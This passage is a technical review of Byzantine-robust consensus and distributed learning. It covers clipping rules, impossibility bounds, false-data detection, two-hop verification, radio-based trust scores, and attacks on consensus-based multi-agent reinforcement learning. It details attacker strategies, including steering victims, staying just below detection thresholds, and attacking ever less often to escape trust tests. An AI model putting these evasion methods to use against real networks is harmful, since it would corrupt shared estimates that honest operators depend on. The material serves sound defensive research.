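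A usable rule comes from treating each link as a constraint that the agents at its two ends must hold equal values. Averaging is then gradient descent on one variable per link (the "dual" problem), and clipping limits how much that variable can change in a round. The designer chooses a bound $F$ on compromised neighbours, and each agent sets its clipping radius to the $2F$-th largest distance among the messages it receives. In the example, the distances are 18, 2, 1 and 1, so $F=1$ gives a radius of 2. An agent with fewer than $2F$ neighbours sets its radius to zero and ignores them all.

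The factor of two ties the limit on the attacker's pull to how much honest agents disagree. At most $F$ of the $2F$ longest differences come from compromised neighbours, so at least $F$ honest neighbours are at least one radius away. As the honest agents approach agreement, the radius and the attacker's pull both shrink towards zero.

For a fully linked network, Gaucher and colleagues prove that the honest agents reach agreement if at most one fifth of the nodes are compromised. The honest agents' mean can still shift, but the total shift over all rounds is limited, whereas under plain averaging a stubborn node can move them any distance. The limit is 25% of the standard deviation of the honest agents' initial values with one compromised node for every hundred honest ones, and 67% with four.

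A single radius for the whole network would avoid one source of this shift. Both agents on a link would clip their difference by the same amount, so clipping wouldn't move the mean when every agent is honest. But a shared radius can't guarantee agreement. Suppose one honest agent holds 1 and all the others hold 0. The compromised nodes also send 0, and they have more links than the agent at 1. To be safe, the network must clip at least as many links as the attackers control. Only the links to the agent at 1 have any difference to clip, so the radius falls to zero and no agent changes its value.

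### The limit for any algorithm

In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) use algebraic connectivity, $\mu_2$, to express how many compromised neighbours a better method could tolerate. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix with each honest agent's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every link between honest agents. $\mu_2$ is zero if the honest agents are disconnected and equals the number of honest agents if every pair is linked.

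If every honest agent may have up to $b$ compromised neighbours, no algorithm can guarantee for every graph with $\mu_2\le 2b$ that the honest agents end up closer, on average, to their initial mean.

The proof uses three clusters of equal size and no invented agents. Every agent is linked to its whole cluster and to $k$ agents in each of the other two, and one entire cluster is compromised. Suppose cluster 1 holds the value $x$, cluster 2 reports $x$ and cluster 3 reports $y$. If cluster 3 is compromised, all the honest agents already hold their mean, so cluster 1 must stay at $x$. If cluster 2 is compromised instead, the agents in cluster 1 receive the same messages, so they must still stay at $x$. By the same argument, cluster 3 must stay at $y$ if cluster 2 sends it $y$. The two honest clusters therefore remain at $x$ and $y$ forever. In this graph $b=k$ and $\mu_2=2k$, which gives the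 limit.

Gaucher and colleagues then prove what particular methods can tolerate. Their own method, CS+, sets its radius to the $2b$-th largest distance. The last column applies the conditions to a test graph with $\mu_2=16$.

| Method | Condition | Compromised share in a fully linked network | Compromised neighbours allowed when $\mu_2=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any algorithm | $\mu_2>2b$ | under 1/3 | 7 |
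| CS+ | $\mu_2>4b$ | under 1/5 | 3 |
| ClippedGossip, if agents knew who was honest | $\mu_2>8b$ | under 1/9 | 1 |
| Discarding the $b$ most distant messages | $\mu_2>8b$ | under 1/9 | 1 |

CS+ is thus within a factor of two of the limit. A fixed radius can't give this kind of guarantee, because an attacker could still move honest agents that already agree. The limit applies to guarantees based only on $\mu_2$ and $b$, so a method may do better on a particular graph.

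All these conditions apply to a single round. Over many rounds, CS+ removes the disagreement among the honest agents, but the shifts in their mean add up. In a poorly connected network, the honest agents can end up in close agreement but further from their initial mean than when they started.

### Attacking the slowest disagreement

Dissensus maximises disagreement only in the next round. Gaucher and colleagues designed the spectral heterogeneity attack to do lasting damage by reinforcing the pattern of disagreement that averaging removes most slowly. The Fiedler vector, an eigenvector of the Laplacian, describes this pattern. Its positive and negative entries usually divide a network into two groups with few links between them, and the attack pushes these groups apart.

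The Fiedler vector for the row of three sensors is proportional to (1, 0, −1). With readings of 9, 10 and 14, the attack pushes the left sensor down and the right one up by equal amounts and does not move the middle one. Dissensus would also push the middle sensor down, but averaging corrects that kind of error quickly.

The main test network had 26 honest agents in two groups of 13, with each agent linked to 8 in the other group, which gives $\mu_2=16$. Each agent had between 1 and 11 compromised neighbours, depending on the test. Gaucher and colleagues tuned the strength of each attack separately against every defence. After 300 rounds of learning to recognise digits, the spectral heterogeneity attack had done more harm than the dissensus attack to three defences, namely ClippedGossip, the rule that discards the most distant messages, and the earlier filter IOS. All three failed well before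 the theoretical limit, while CS+ held up much better. The learning experiments used only one random seed each, but the averaging experiments on the same graph used six.

Clipping still needs a well-connected network. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) lists this as a remaining limitation of robust methods for sparse graphs, since the honest nodes have to stay connected among themselves. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) has agents drop links at random as well as clip messages. In digit-recognition tests, the combination was up to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than a trimmed mean under stealthy attacks, and training still converged when attackers got past the dropout.

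### Noisy links and attackers who wait

Radio links add another difficulty because they distort honest messages too. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this noise accumulates as models pass from node to node. An attacker that sends the average of the honest models then has a less noisy model than any honest node, so its model tends to score better on a test based on loss. The steering attack gains weight in a similar way, by sending a message with no measurement noise.

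FedSharp screens and averages models without clipping. Each node first rejects models that differ from the median mainly in one parameter. It ranks the rest by loss on its own data, averages the best ones, and trains with two penalties that limit the effects of noise and of differences in data.

Sinha and colleagues tested FedSharp on a ring of 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine. Some attackers sent random models. Others behaved honestly for 20 rounds and then sent the honest average with a large change to one parameter. On handwritten digits, FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy, compared with 29.4% to 38.1% for Basil, an earlier method that selects a single model by its loss. On small photographs, FedSharp reached 32.8% to 48.8% and Basil 10.0% to 30.5%. Basil had rejected all the random models, so channel noise must explain most of its failure there.

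The ring is less sparse than it sounds, because each FedSharp node receives models from 66 of the other 99 nodes, while Basil nodes used only 10. The paper also acknowledges that one of the smaller differences, 33.0% against 31.6% for a version of Basil that shares some data, could be due to chance because it comes from a single run.

Waiting 20 rounds gained the attackers little, probably because FedSharp screens only the current models and keeps no record of past behaviour. After screening, the attackers' models made up only about 2% of the average. But the screen checks for one conspicuous parameter, so it could miss a steering message that spreads its change over all the parameters. With the published threshold, it can't reject any model with fewer than 49 parameters, such as a sensor's position estimate, which has two.

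### The most that one clipped neighbour can do

What does clipping do when the attacker's steps are smaller than the radius? It leaves the message unchanged, so the attack works exactly as it would without clipping. The protection lies in the ceiling on larger steps. A compromised neighbour with weight $a$ can move an agent by at most

$$a\,\tau$$

per round, whatever it sends. He and colleagues use this bound inside their proof.

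Meanwhile, the agent's own data pull it back by $\mu x$ per round on average, where $x$ is its distance from the true state. The data outweigh the attacker when $\mu x>a\tau$, so the attacker can hold the agent no further away than

$$x_{\max}=\frac{a\,\tau}{\mu}.$$

The small step size again weakens the defense. With $\mu=0.01$ and $a=0.2$, the agent can end up 20 radii from its true state. The table lists $x_{\max}$ for the two-target simulation, where the chosen state is 0.566 away and a lone agent's error is typically about 0.04.

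| Radius | $a=0.05$ | $a=0.2$ | $a$ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.12 | chosen state |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | chosen state | chosen state |

With fixed weights, tiny steps are a poor choice for the attacker. If the victim gives itself a weight of 0.8 and the attacker 0.2, the published steering messages would hold the victim only about 0.027 from its true state. The attacker does better by using the full radius, as the strategic agent in the opinion models does. It can do this without knowing the victim's estimate by always sending its chosen state, because the victim shortens the difference between that state and its own estimate but keeps the direction.

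Honest neighbours keep the agent much closer to its target if they share that target and stay at it. If their total weight $h$ is larger than $a$, the agent settles about $a\tau/(h+\mu)$ from the target. With $h=0.6$ and $a=0.2$, that is about a third of one radius. Adaptive weights would shrink for these neighbours as the agent moved away, but under clipping the neighbours keep pulling it back.

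If the neighbours are under attack too, they all move together, and the limit on displacement returns to $a\tau/\mu$. Attackers that reach only some of the agents cause a smaller mean displacement. If every agent uses the same radius and honest neighbours weight each other equally, the pulls between honest agents cancel in the average. The mean displacement is then at most $\bar a\tau/\mu$, where $\bar a$ is the average weight that honest agents give to compromised neighbours. If one agent in ten has a compromised neighbour with a weight of 0.2, a radius of 0.006 limits the mean displacement to 0.012.

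Noise prevents the designer from making the radius as small as the table suggests. In the simulation, the intermediate estimates of two settled agents typically differ by at least 0.008, because each contains the noise of its own latest reading. A radius of 0.002 would therefore shorten most honest messages. Reducing the step size doesn't help, because the noise and the radius it requires both shrink in proportion to $\mu$, so the ratio $\tau/\mu$ stays the same, as with the error of centerpoints. The momentum method used by He and colleagues reduces the noise by having each agent follow a running average of its recent corrections. If the newest correction counts for 10%, the noise in a step falls to about 23% of its former size, which should allow a correspondingly smaller radius.

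With adaptive weights, the limit on the victim's error is too high to be useful, because the steering attacker's weight approaches 1 and the victim can then end up a hundred radii from its true state. A radius of 0.03 would rarely shorten the published attack's messages, so the victims would still reach the attacker's chosen state. The convergence proofs don't cover this case because they assume fixed weights that are equal in both directions between honest agents.

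The computable radius fails when the network has a second target, even with fixed weights. If an agent has at least $2F$ neighbours that aim at the other target, its radius grows to about 1.13, the distance between the targets. A false message from halfway between the targets then exerts its full pull. The honest neighbours with the other target pull in the same direction, and in the proofs, agreement on the mean of the honest estimates counts as success. In an evenly split network, that mean is (0.5, 0.5), which is also the state the attacker chose.

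## Can the network detect and exclude a node that falsifies its messages?

Clipping limits the damage a compromised neighbour does in each round, but the neighbour stays in the network and can attack again in the next. Detection is meant to end the attack by identifying the compromised node so that its links can be cut. One message rarely gives enough evidence for this, so detectors also use a neighbour's past behaviour, reports from other agents, or the radio signal itself. If a detector wrongly flags an honest agent and its neighbours exclude it, that agent can no longer share its data. In a sparse network, it may also have been the only link between two groups.

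A node can falsify its messages in two ways. It can send something other than the average the update rule requires, or it can start from a false value and then follow the rule exactly. Breaking the rule leaves evidence that a false starting value does not, because neighbours know the rule and may know the numbers that went into the average. The false reading of 28 in the earlier three-agent example was a false starting value.

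### False starting values

*Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney, 2015) analyses false starting values in a network of radios that must decide whether a signal is present. Each radio's starting value is the total energy of $M$ samples. If the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the expected total is $M\sigma^2$ without a signal and $(M+\eta)\sigma^2$ with one, where $\eta$ measures the signal's strength relative to the noise. The radios then average their totals by consensus and compare the result with a threshold.

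In the worst case, a compromised radio knows whether there is a signal. With probability $p$, it adds $\Delta$ to its total when there is none and subtracts $\Delta$ when there is one. The signal raises an honest radio's average report by $\eta\sigma^2$, but it changes a compromised radio's by $\eta\sigma^2-2p\Delta$. With equal weights, these changes cancel when the compromised share of the network is

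$$\frac{f}{N}=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2p\Delta}.$$

The expected final average is then the same with or without a signal, so the network cannot use it to detect one. Two radios out of six can cause this by always falsifying their messages with $\Delta=1.5\,\eta\sigma^2$, and one radio can do it with twice that value. Therefore, no fixed share of honest radios is enough to prevent the attack if the attacker can choose $\Delta$ freely.

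In the standard weighted version of consensus, a radio can also lie about its weight, because each radio chooses the weight of its own reading. A radio with a large weight moves only slightly towards its neighbours in each round, and the network settles at the weighted mean of the starting values. If two honest radios hold 0 and 2 with weights of 1, a third that holds 10 and gives itself a weight of 98 brings all three to 9.82. The third radio behaves almost like a stubborn node, but it follows the consensus rule, and an honest radio with very good data might choose the same weight.

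Kailkhura and colleagues have each radio's neighbours assign its weight, so a compromised radio can no longer raise its own weight. The new update reaches the same weighted mean.

### Learning how a neighbour lies

The neighbours then need to know what weight a liar deserves. Kailkhura and colleagues choose the weights that best separate the final averages with and without a signal, relative to their noise. For each radio this gives

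$$w=\frac{\eta\sigma^2-2p\Delta}{2M\sigma^4+p(1-p)\Delta^2},$$

which is the change the signal makes to its average report, divided by the variance of its reports when there is no signal. An honest radio has $p=0$.

One simulation used $M=12$, $\eta=3$, $\sigma^2=0.5$, $p=0.5$ and $\Delta=9$. An honest radio got a weight of 0.25 and a compromised one −0.29. The negative weight makes the network count a high report from that radio as evidence against a signal. This worked better than excluding the compromised radios, but the advantage depends on the assumption that the attacker knows whether a signal is present. By the same formulas, a compromised radio contributes almost six times as much useful information as an honest one, because its false reports reveal what the attacker knows. An attacker that had to guess from its own noisy reading would reveal much less.

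In practice, neighbouring radios must estimate $p$ and $\Delta$ from past reports. An honest radio's reports form one cluster when a signal is present and another when it is absent. A radio that falsifies only some of its reports produces two clusters in each case. Each radio fits both models to a neighbour's reports and picks the more likely one. This requires feedback on whether a signal was present in each past interval. In a six-radio network with two falsifying radios, the learned weights did almost as well as the ideal ones after four batches of 20 intervals. Kailkhura and colleagues don't report how often the method mistook honest radios for falsifying ones.

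That rate could be high, because two fitted clusters can always match the same data at least as well as one. The test as written has no penalty for the extra parameters, so it will tend to label honest radios as falsifying. A wrongly accused radio keeps about the same weight, though, because the weight under either label is the change in the average report divided by the variance. False accusations do less harm with this method than with any other discussed here.

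The feedback is harder to supply in a sensor network. A sensor looking for a leak doesn't later receive the leak's true location, so it has no data for learning the weights. A steering attacker could also behave honestly until the learning period ends.

### Staying under a known threshold

Most of the defences that Kailkhura and colleagues review exclude neighbours whose values deviate too far from the local mean. One of them discards the most distant value in every round, so it can handle only one Byzantine node and discards an honest value when no Byzantine node is present. A fixed threshold avoids having to discard a value every round, but an attacker that knows the threshold can stay just below it.

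Suppose three fully linked agents weight each other equally and exclude any neighbour whose value differs from their own by more than 0.3. The two honest agents start at 1. If the compromised agent always sends 0.3 more than their current value, they move up by 0.1 per round and reach 10 after 90 rounds without ever excluding it. Yan, Li and colleagues (2012) studied this kind of covert adaptive attack on spectrum sensing, in which radios decide together whether a channel is free. They proposed an outlier test with an adaptive threshold.

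Honest agents in plain consensus gradually come to agree, so an adaptive threshold can help by making the test stricter over time. If the threshold in the example shrinks by a third each round, the attacker can move the honest agents by only 0.3 in total. But the threshold must not shrink faster than the honest agents' disagreement. In the row of three sensors with Metropolis weights, that disagreement eventually shrinks by a third per round, so a threshold that halved each round would eventually cut every link.

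In a network that keeps learning, noise makes sensors' messages differ even after the sensors have settled, typically by at least 0.008 in the steering simulation. A threshold much below that would exclude honest neighbours. The first steering message differs from the victim's estimate by only about 0.001, so it would easily pass any usable threshold.

The designer can also make the threshold unpredictable. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, Kallas (2025) treats the choice of false measurement and threshold as a game between the attacker and the designer. In the examples with 20 sensors, both sides do best by choosing at random. The equilibrium payoff rises from 0.018 to 0.110 when the share under attack rises from 10% to 20%, so randomness reduces the advantage of knowing the rule but doesn't protect a heavily compromised network.

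### Spotting the neighbour that doesn't move

A stubborn node is unusual because the other nodes move towards it. In *Detection of Insider Attacks in Distributed Projected Subgradient Algorithms*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) use this to find insider attackers among agents that minimise a sum of private cost functions. In their model, the attackers send a common target value plus random noise that decays over time.

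The simplest score, called the temporal difference, is a neighbour's last value minus its first, averaged over its coordinates and over several complete runs. In the simulations, attackers' targets average 0 and honest starting values average 0.5, so a successful attack gives honest neighbours a score of about −0.5 and the attacker a score near 0. An agent suspects an attack if its neighbours' scores differ too much, and then blames the neighbour whose score is closest to 0.

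A second score, the spatial difference, adds up how far a neighbour is from the neighbourhood's average throughout the run. Wu and colleagues also feed each type of score into neural networks, which learn the decision rule from labelled examples instead of using a hand-set threshold. The detection network learned from 30,000 examples, a third of them without an attacker.

The main tests used a grid of nine agents with four neighbours each, over runs of 2,000 steps. The results are plotted as curves of detections against false alarms, with no single error rate. The neural versions generally did better than the plain scores. With data from two runs, the spatial version could identify the attacking neighbour perfectly, while the temporal version needed five runs to do well. The neural networks also worked with several attackers and on a network of 20 agents.

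All the scores depend on knowing in advance that attackers and honest agents start, on average, from different values. Detection got worse when Wu and colleagues narrowed that difference. The temporal score also identifies the attacker only after the honest agents have moved to its target, which is too late to protect the first runs. A false accusation is harmful because an agent disconnects from the accused neighbour at the next exchange, which in the grid means losing a quarter of its neighbours.

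A steering attacker would look quite different from the insiders in these tests. It starts next to its victim and moves with it, so its last value minus its first is almost the same as the victim's. The temporal score would class it as honest, and it is closer to the victim than an honest neighbour is. A neural network might learn to recognise steering from examples, but Wu and colleagues didn't train one on it.

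They propose that agents train the detectors together by averaging their models with those of their neighbours. This helps agents that have little data of their own, but it also exposes the detectors to the attack they are supposed to detect, since a compromised node could send a false model during training.

### Recomputing a neighbour's update

If agents also pass on the values they received, a neighbour can check their arithmetic. In the two-hop schemes from *Secure Consensus with Distributed Detection via Two-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2021), each message contains the sender's new value, the previous values of its neighbours, and a list of the nodes it considers malicious. The receiver recomputes the average and compares it with the value the sender reported.

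In one of their examples, an agent holds 10 and its four neighbours hold 8, 4, 9 and 6. If it weights all five values equally, its next value must be 7.4. If it sends 9 instead, its neighbours notice immediately. It could make this value look correct by claiming that the neighbour holding 9 had sent 17, but that neighbour and any other agent in its range would know the claim is false.

Two compromised neighbours can cover for each other by altering each other's values, and only an honest node that hears both can expose this. Yuan and Ishii's first scheme therefore requires every linked pair to have at least $F-1$ common neighbours, where $F$ is the maximum number of compromised nodes in the network. It also needs secure mobile agents that check every accusation and announce the result to the whole network. The second scheme replaces the mobile agents with voting. A node must either hear its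 neighbour's neighbours directly or receive their values over at least $2F+1$ two-hop paths, so that the true value wins a majority.

Under these conditions, the schemes detect every node that breaks the rule and never exclude an honest node for following it. They can work even when most nodes are compromised. In a nearly complete network of nine nodes, six began to cheat in round 3, and the honest nodes excluded them in the next round. The filter that drops extreme values can tolerate at most four compromised nodes out of nine.

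Yuan and Ishii also simulated 100 sensors scattered over a square, with starting values between 0 and 100. When the malicious nodes always sent 120, both schemes reached agreement about as often as a network without attackers. When each malicious node instead altered one of the values it passed on, the scheme with mobile agents still worked, but the voting scheme did worse than the filter because many sensors had too few paths for a reliable vote. Adding sixteen relay stations with longer range largely solved the problem.

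This test cannot detect false starting values. Yuan and Ishii's method excludes nodes that start outside a preset safe range, but an attacker can still use any false starting value within that range.

Both schemes guard against malicious accusers. The mobile agents label a node as malicious if its accusation is false, and the voting scheme ignores accusations until $F+1$ neighbours have made them. Both schemes have less protection against accidents. The test requires an exact match, so one corrupted packet could permanently exclude an honest node. A real network would have to allow small differences, which would give the attacker a known threshold again. With a tolerance of 0.3, the compromised agent in the three-agent example could move the others by 0.1 per round, as before.

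The schemes also assume broadcast messages. Without broadcast, a Byzantine node could send 5 to one neighbour and 6 to another. When these neighbours pass on what they received, each would appear to the other to have altered the value, making honest agents look guilty. Signed messages would solve this, because two different signed values for the same round would prove which node had falsified its messages.

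### When part of the update is private

Exact recomputation would catch a steering attack at its first false step in plain consensus, but not in a diffusion network, where the update also includes the sender's private reading. A neighbour could reconstruct the average that the sender should have started from, but it couldn't check the rest of the message, so the attacker can claim that its readings caused the difference.

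The claim is plausible in any single round, because the attacker moves its victim by much less than an honest learning step. Over many rounds, though, the attacker's steps keep pointing the same way while a settled sensor's steps mostly cancel, so a neighbour could add up the apparent learning steps and look for a drift.

This test would be slow. An attacker that has almost all of the victim's weight from the start makes the victim drift by about 0.064 in 60 rounds. By then, the sum of a settled sensor's steps has a standard deviation of 0.032 in each coordinate, so about one honest sensor in seven would drift at least as far. After 300 rounds, only about one in 500 would, but the victim would already be 45% of the way to the attacker's chosen state. Sensors that are still learning or following a moving target also drift, which would make false accusations more common. None of the published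 two-hop schemes includes such a test.

### Replacing the lost links

Even a correct exclusion can split the honest agents into separate groups. *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding new links. Agents run a similar two-hop test and announce any node that fails it. The remaining agents then choose new neighbours from a list of possible links drawn up in advance. The honest agents can always reconnect if this list forms an $(F+1)$-robust graph, whereas the filter needs a $(2F+1)$-robust graph.

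The method chooses the links by making one agent the leader and giving every agent a score derived from the map of possible links. The leader has the lowest score, and every other agent has at least one possible neighbour with a lower score. Each agent listens only to neighbours with lower scores, so every chain of links leads back to the leader.

In a ten-agent simulation by Gao and colleagues, two agents started sending false values in round 120. In round 400, one of them stopped and a third agent started. Excluding the third agent cut two honest agents off from the others, so a method that only removes agents could no longer bring all the honest agents to agreement. Adding new links allowed them to agree. Gao and colleagues measure the remaining disagreement but give no rates of missed or false detections.

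As stated, the test only checks whether a neighbour's value follows from the values it passes on, so a Byzantine node that forged those values to match would pass. The way agents choose links also means that the leader uses no other agent's values, so all the other agents converge to its value instead of to an average. This satisfies the definition of consensus but loses the accuracy that sensors gain from averaging. The leader could also be a compromised node that hasn't attacked yet. In the simulation, the trusted agents included one such node when they chose their first leader, although they happened to choose an honest one.

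### Trust from radio signals

Physical evidence can help identify an attacker when the content of the messages does not. An agent can compare the direction of a radio signal with the position its sender claims, or notice that several supposed senders share one transmitter. Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, turn such observations into a trust score between 0 and 1 for each transmission. The score is noisy, but it is lower on average when the sender is attacking.

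Earlier methods in this line of work compared a neighbour's average score with 0.5, so they miss attackers who attack only occasionally. If honest transmissions score 0.8 on average and attacks score 0.2, a node that attacks in 30% of rounds averages 0.62 and passes the test.

Akgün and colleagues instead compare neighbours with each other. Each agent adds up each neighbour's scores and trusts those whose totals are within $\xi_t$ of the highest. This threshold grows over time, for example as $\xi_t=(t+1)^{0.75}$. Random differences between honest neighbours' totals grow only like the square root of time, so they eventually stay inside the threshold. A regular attacker's total falls behind in proportion to time, so the agent eventually stops trusting it.

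For an agent with $n$ neighbours, the probability of excluding a given honest neighbour in round $t$ is at most

$$n\,e^{-\xi_t^2/(2(t+1))}.$$

Let $g$ be the difference between the average scores of honest transmissions and attacks, and let $S_t$ be the attacker's expected number of attacks so far. (If the attacker adapts to its own past, $S_t$ adds up the lowest attack probability in each round.) Once $gS_t$ is larger than $\xi_t$, the probability of still trusting the attacker is at most

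$$e^{-(gS_t-\xi_t)^2/(2(t+1))}.$$

The table applies the second bound to the example, where $g=0.6$.

| Share of rounds with an attack | Rounds until the chance of trusting the attacker is below 5% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 83 |
| 50% | 610 |
| 30% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 126,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual detection may be faster. But a node that attacks less and less often can escape detection altogether. If its probability of attacking in round $t$ is $t^{-0.3}$, it attacks about 900 times in the first 10,000 rounds. Its total score is then about 540 points behind, but the threshold has grown to 1,000, and the deficit remains below the threshold in all later rounds.

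False accusations do little lasting harm here, because agents reconsider every neighbour in every round. With ten neighbours, the chance of excluding a given honest neighbour is at most 10% after 83 rounds and below one in 10,000 by round 610. Agents can also wait and collect scores before they start averaging.

The radio test does not use the content of messages, so it could detect a slow steering attack just as well as a crude one if the attacker has invented identities or lied about its position. It would not detect a captured sensor that transmits from its usual place with its own radio. That sensor would have the same trust scores as an honest one, $g$ would be zero, and the agents would never exclude it.

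### Testing the readings instead of the messages

In target tracking, each agent predicts its next measurement from its current estimate. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the innovation. In *Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks*, Ghods and Doostmohammadian (2025) have each agent test its own innovation. If the innovation exceeds a threshold, the agent ignores the measurement and relies on its prediction for that round.

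The threshold combines limits on the noise, a bound on the agent's estimation error, and the largest disagreement between any two agents in the network. An agent with only local information can't compute the last term, which is a problem in a distributed system. The term also helps the attacker, since false data that increases the disagreement between agents raises every agent's threshold.

Another weakness is that the error bound keeps growing. In the published formula, each round multiplies the bound by the norm of the motion model, which is always more than 1 when the target has a nearly constant velocity. With a sampling interval of 0.1, the bound at least doubles about every 14 rounds. Good measurements never reduce it, so the threshold eventually becomes too high to flag anything. The published tests may have been too short to show this.

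Ghods and Doostmohammadian tested the method against large false measurements at two agents, false measurements of mixed sizes at half the agents, and short bursts. In the first test, the method identified both agents. In the second, it missed some of the weaker attacks near the threshold but still reduced the mean squared error by about 65% compared with the same algorithm without detection. Ghods and Doostmohammadian don't give rates of missed attacks or false alarms. After a false alarm, an agent loses only one measurement and keeps all its neighbours.

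The method defends against false readings but not false messages, and a node that falsifies its messages has no reason to run the test honestly. The test could also help a steering attack, because a steered victim's predictions fit its own correct measurements poorly. If the innovation (the difference between measurement and prediction) exceeds the threshold, the victim discards the correct measurement and keeps the false estimate. A check by local loss would instead treat the same mismatch as evidence against the neighbour's message.

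## Do these attacks and defences carry over to reinforcement learners and language-model agents?

Reinforcement learners learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In many networks, they combine their estimates by averaging, so a stubborn node can steer them much as it steers sensors. Language-model agents exchange written answers, which can't be averaged. Bounds on compromised neighbours and conditions on the graph still make sense for these agents, because both depend only on the number of nodes and links. Defences that measure the distance between estimates would need another way to compare written answers.

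### One agent's reward becomes everyone's

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study agents that act in a shared environment, where each receives a private reward. The agents want to maximise the average of all their rewards, which none of them can observe. Each agent therefore learns three things:

- an estimate $\bar r$ of the team's average reward for each situation and action
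- an estimate $V$ of the total future reward that each situation promises, known as the critic
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action and is known as the actor.

In every round, an agent adjusts the two estimates slightly to fit its own latest reward, sends them to its neighbours and averages what it receives. This is a diffusion update. The agent keeps its policy and rewards to itself. It makes an action more likely if the action turned out better than expected, which it judges by

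$$\Delta=\bar r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

Here action $a$ has led from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent's own reward doesn't appear in this formula and affects the policy only through the estimates, which the whole network shares.

The compromised agent learns from its own rewards but skips the averaging. Suppose three agents must choose between two joint plans. Plan A gives each honest agent a reward of 3 and the compromised agent nothing, while plan B gives the compromised agent 5 and the others nothing. The team average is 2 for A and 1.67 for B, so an honest network learns to choose A. If the compromised agent skips the averaging, all three come to estimate the team average as 0 for A and 5 for B. The honest agents then choose B, which earns them nothing.

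The proof first treats the policies as fixed. The compromised agent ignores its neighbours and learns alone, so its estimates converge to the best fit to its own rewards. The honest agents keep averaging while their learning steps shrink to zero, so their estimates converge to the compromised agent's, just as other agents converge to Sundaram and Gharesifard's stubborn node.

The proof then lets the policies change, but much more slowly than the estimates. At each stage, the honest agents improve their policies using estimates that describe the attacker's rewards. Because these estimates are approximate, the policies end up near a local maximum of the attacker's objective rather than exactly at one.

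This attacker needs far less knowledge than one that steers sensors with adaptive weights. It can also make the others behave in a certain way by pretending to be rewarded when they do.

Figura and colleagues tested the attack with five fully linked agents on a 6×6 grid. Each agent had to reach its own target cell and was penalised for its distance from that cell and for collisions. After 200 training episodes without an attacker, all five agents reached their targets. When one agent was an attacker, it was the only one to reach its target.

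The attacker's reward in this test depended only on its own position and collisions, so agents that adopted its objective had no reason to go anywhere in particular. The test therefore shows that the attack stops honest agents from reaching their goals, but not that the attacker can steer them to a behaviour it chooses. The proof supports that second claim only for linear estimates, and the agents in the test used neural networks.

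### Trimming one number instead of many

An obvious defence is to apply the filter from LeBlanc and colleagues to each parameter separately. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows with a small example why this can fail. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one situation and −3, −2 and −1 in another, and the two situations are equally common. The agents describe the average reward with two parameters: its level in the first situation, which should be 2, and the change from the first situation to the second, which should be −4.

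A Byzantine agent always sends 5 for the level and −10 for the change. For each parameter, every agent drops the highest and lowest of the four values. Dropping the 5 and the lowest honest level biases the level upwards, while dropping the −10 and the highest honest change biases the change downwards. On average, the level settles at 3.5 and the change at −6. The agents then predict a reward of 3.5 in the first situation, although none of them ever receives more than 3.

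The improved method uses the fact that all the agents describe situations with the same list of features $\phi$. An honest learning step always moves the parameters in the direction of the current features, and only its length depends on the private reward. When agent $i$, whose parameters are $v_i$, receives parameters $\tilde v_j$ from neighbour $j$, it calculates

$$\epsilon_{ij}=\frac{\phi^{\mathsf T}(\tilde v_j-v_i)}{\alpha\,\|\phi\|^2},$$

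where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the two agents already agreed before this round, $\epsilon_{ij}$ is exactly the neighbour's prediction error. Agent $i$ applies LeBlanc and colleagues' filter to these errors, with $H$ in place of $F$, and takes a learning step the size of the resulting average. A Byzantine message can contain thousands of parameters, but it influences the agent only through this one number. The network therefore needs no more links when the number of parameters grows, unlike with centerpoints.

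The guarantee requires a $(2H+1)$-robust graph. The abstract allows up to $H$ Byzantine neighbours for each honest agent, but the formal assumption allows only $H$ Byzantine agents in the whole network. Under these conditions, the honest agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local maximum of their own team's average reward. That neighbourhood grows with the differences between the honest agents' rewards. If their rewards are identical, it shrinks to a point and false messages do no lasting harm. Similarly, in distributed optimisation, the honest agents' result is safe only if their own data already support it.

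The guarantee covers false messages but not harmful actions. If a Byzantine robot blocks a doorway, the honest robots can only learn the best policy with the doorway blocked. The proof also assumes that the Byzantine agents eventually stop changing their behaviour.

Figura and colleagues tested a neural-network version on a similar grid, with 10,000 training episodes and five runs per setting. One attacker was greedy and skipped the averaging, as in the original attack. Another always sent the same parameters, and a third sent estimates trained on the negative of the honest agents' rewards. The honest agents did badly against all three attackers without trimming, but learned near-optimal policies when they trimmed with $H=1$.

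However, the neural-network version applies the new method only to the last layer. It trims each hidden-layer parameter separately, the method that failed in the small example. None of the three attackers chose its messages to exploit this, and the proof covers only linear estimates.

### Finding compromised traffic lights

A filter limits the damage during training, but agents can also be compromised afterwards. In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) tries to identify such agents in simulated city grids with 25 or 100 traffic lights. Each light is an agent that has already learned when to change and which neighbours to listen to.

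Some compromised lights stuck to one signal or coordinated their signals. Others received inverted or randomly noisy traffic readings. To track behaviour, the detectors grouped traffic conditions into eight types and recorded how each light moved between combinations of condition and signal. To track communication, they measured how far each light's choice of neighbours departed from a standard pattern. An anomaly detector then ranked the lights by how unusual they were.

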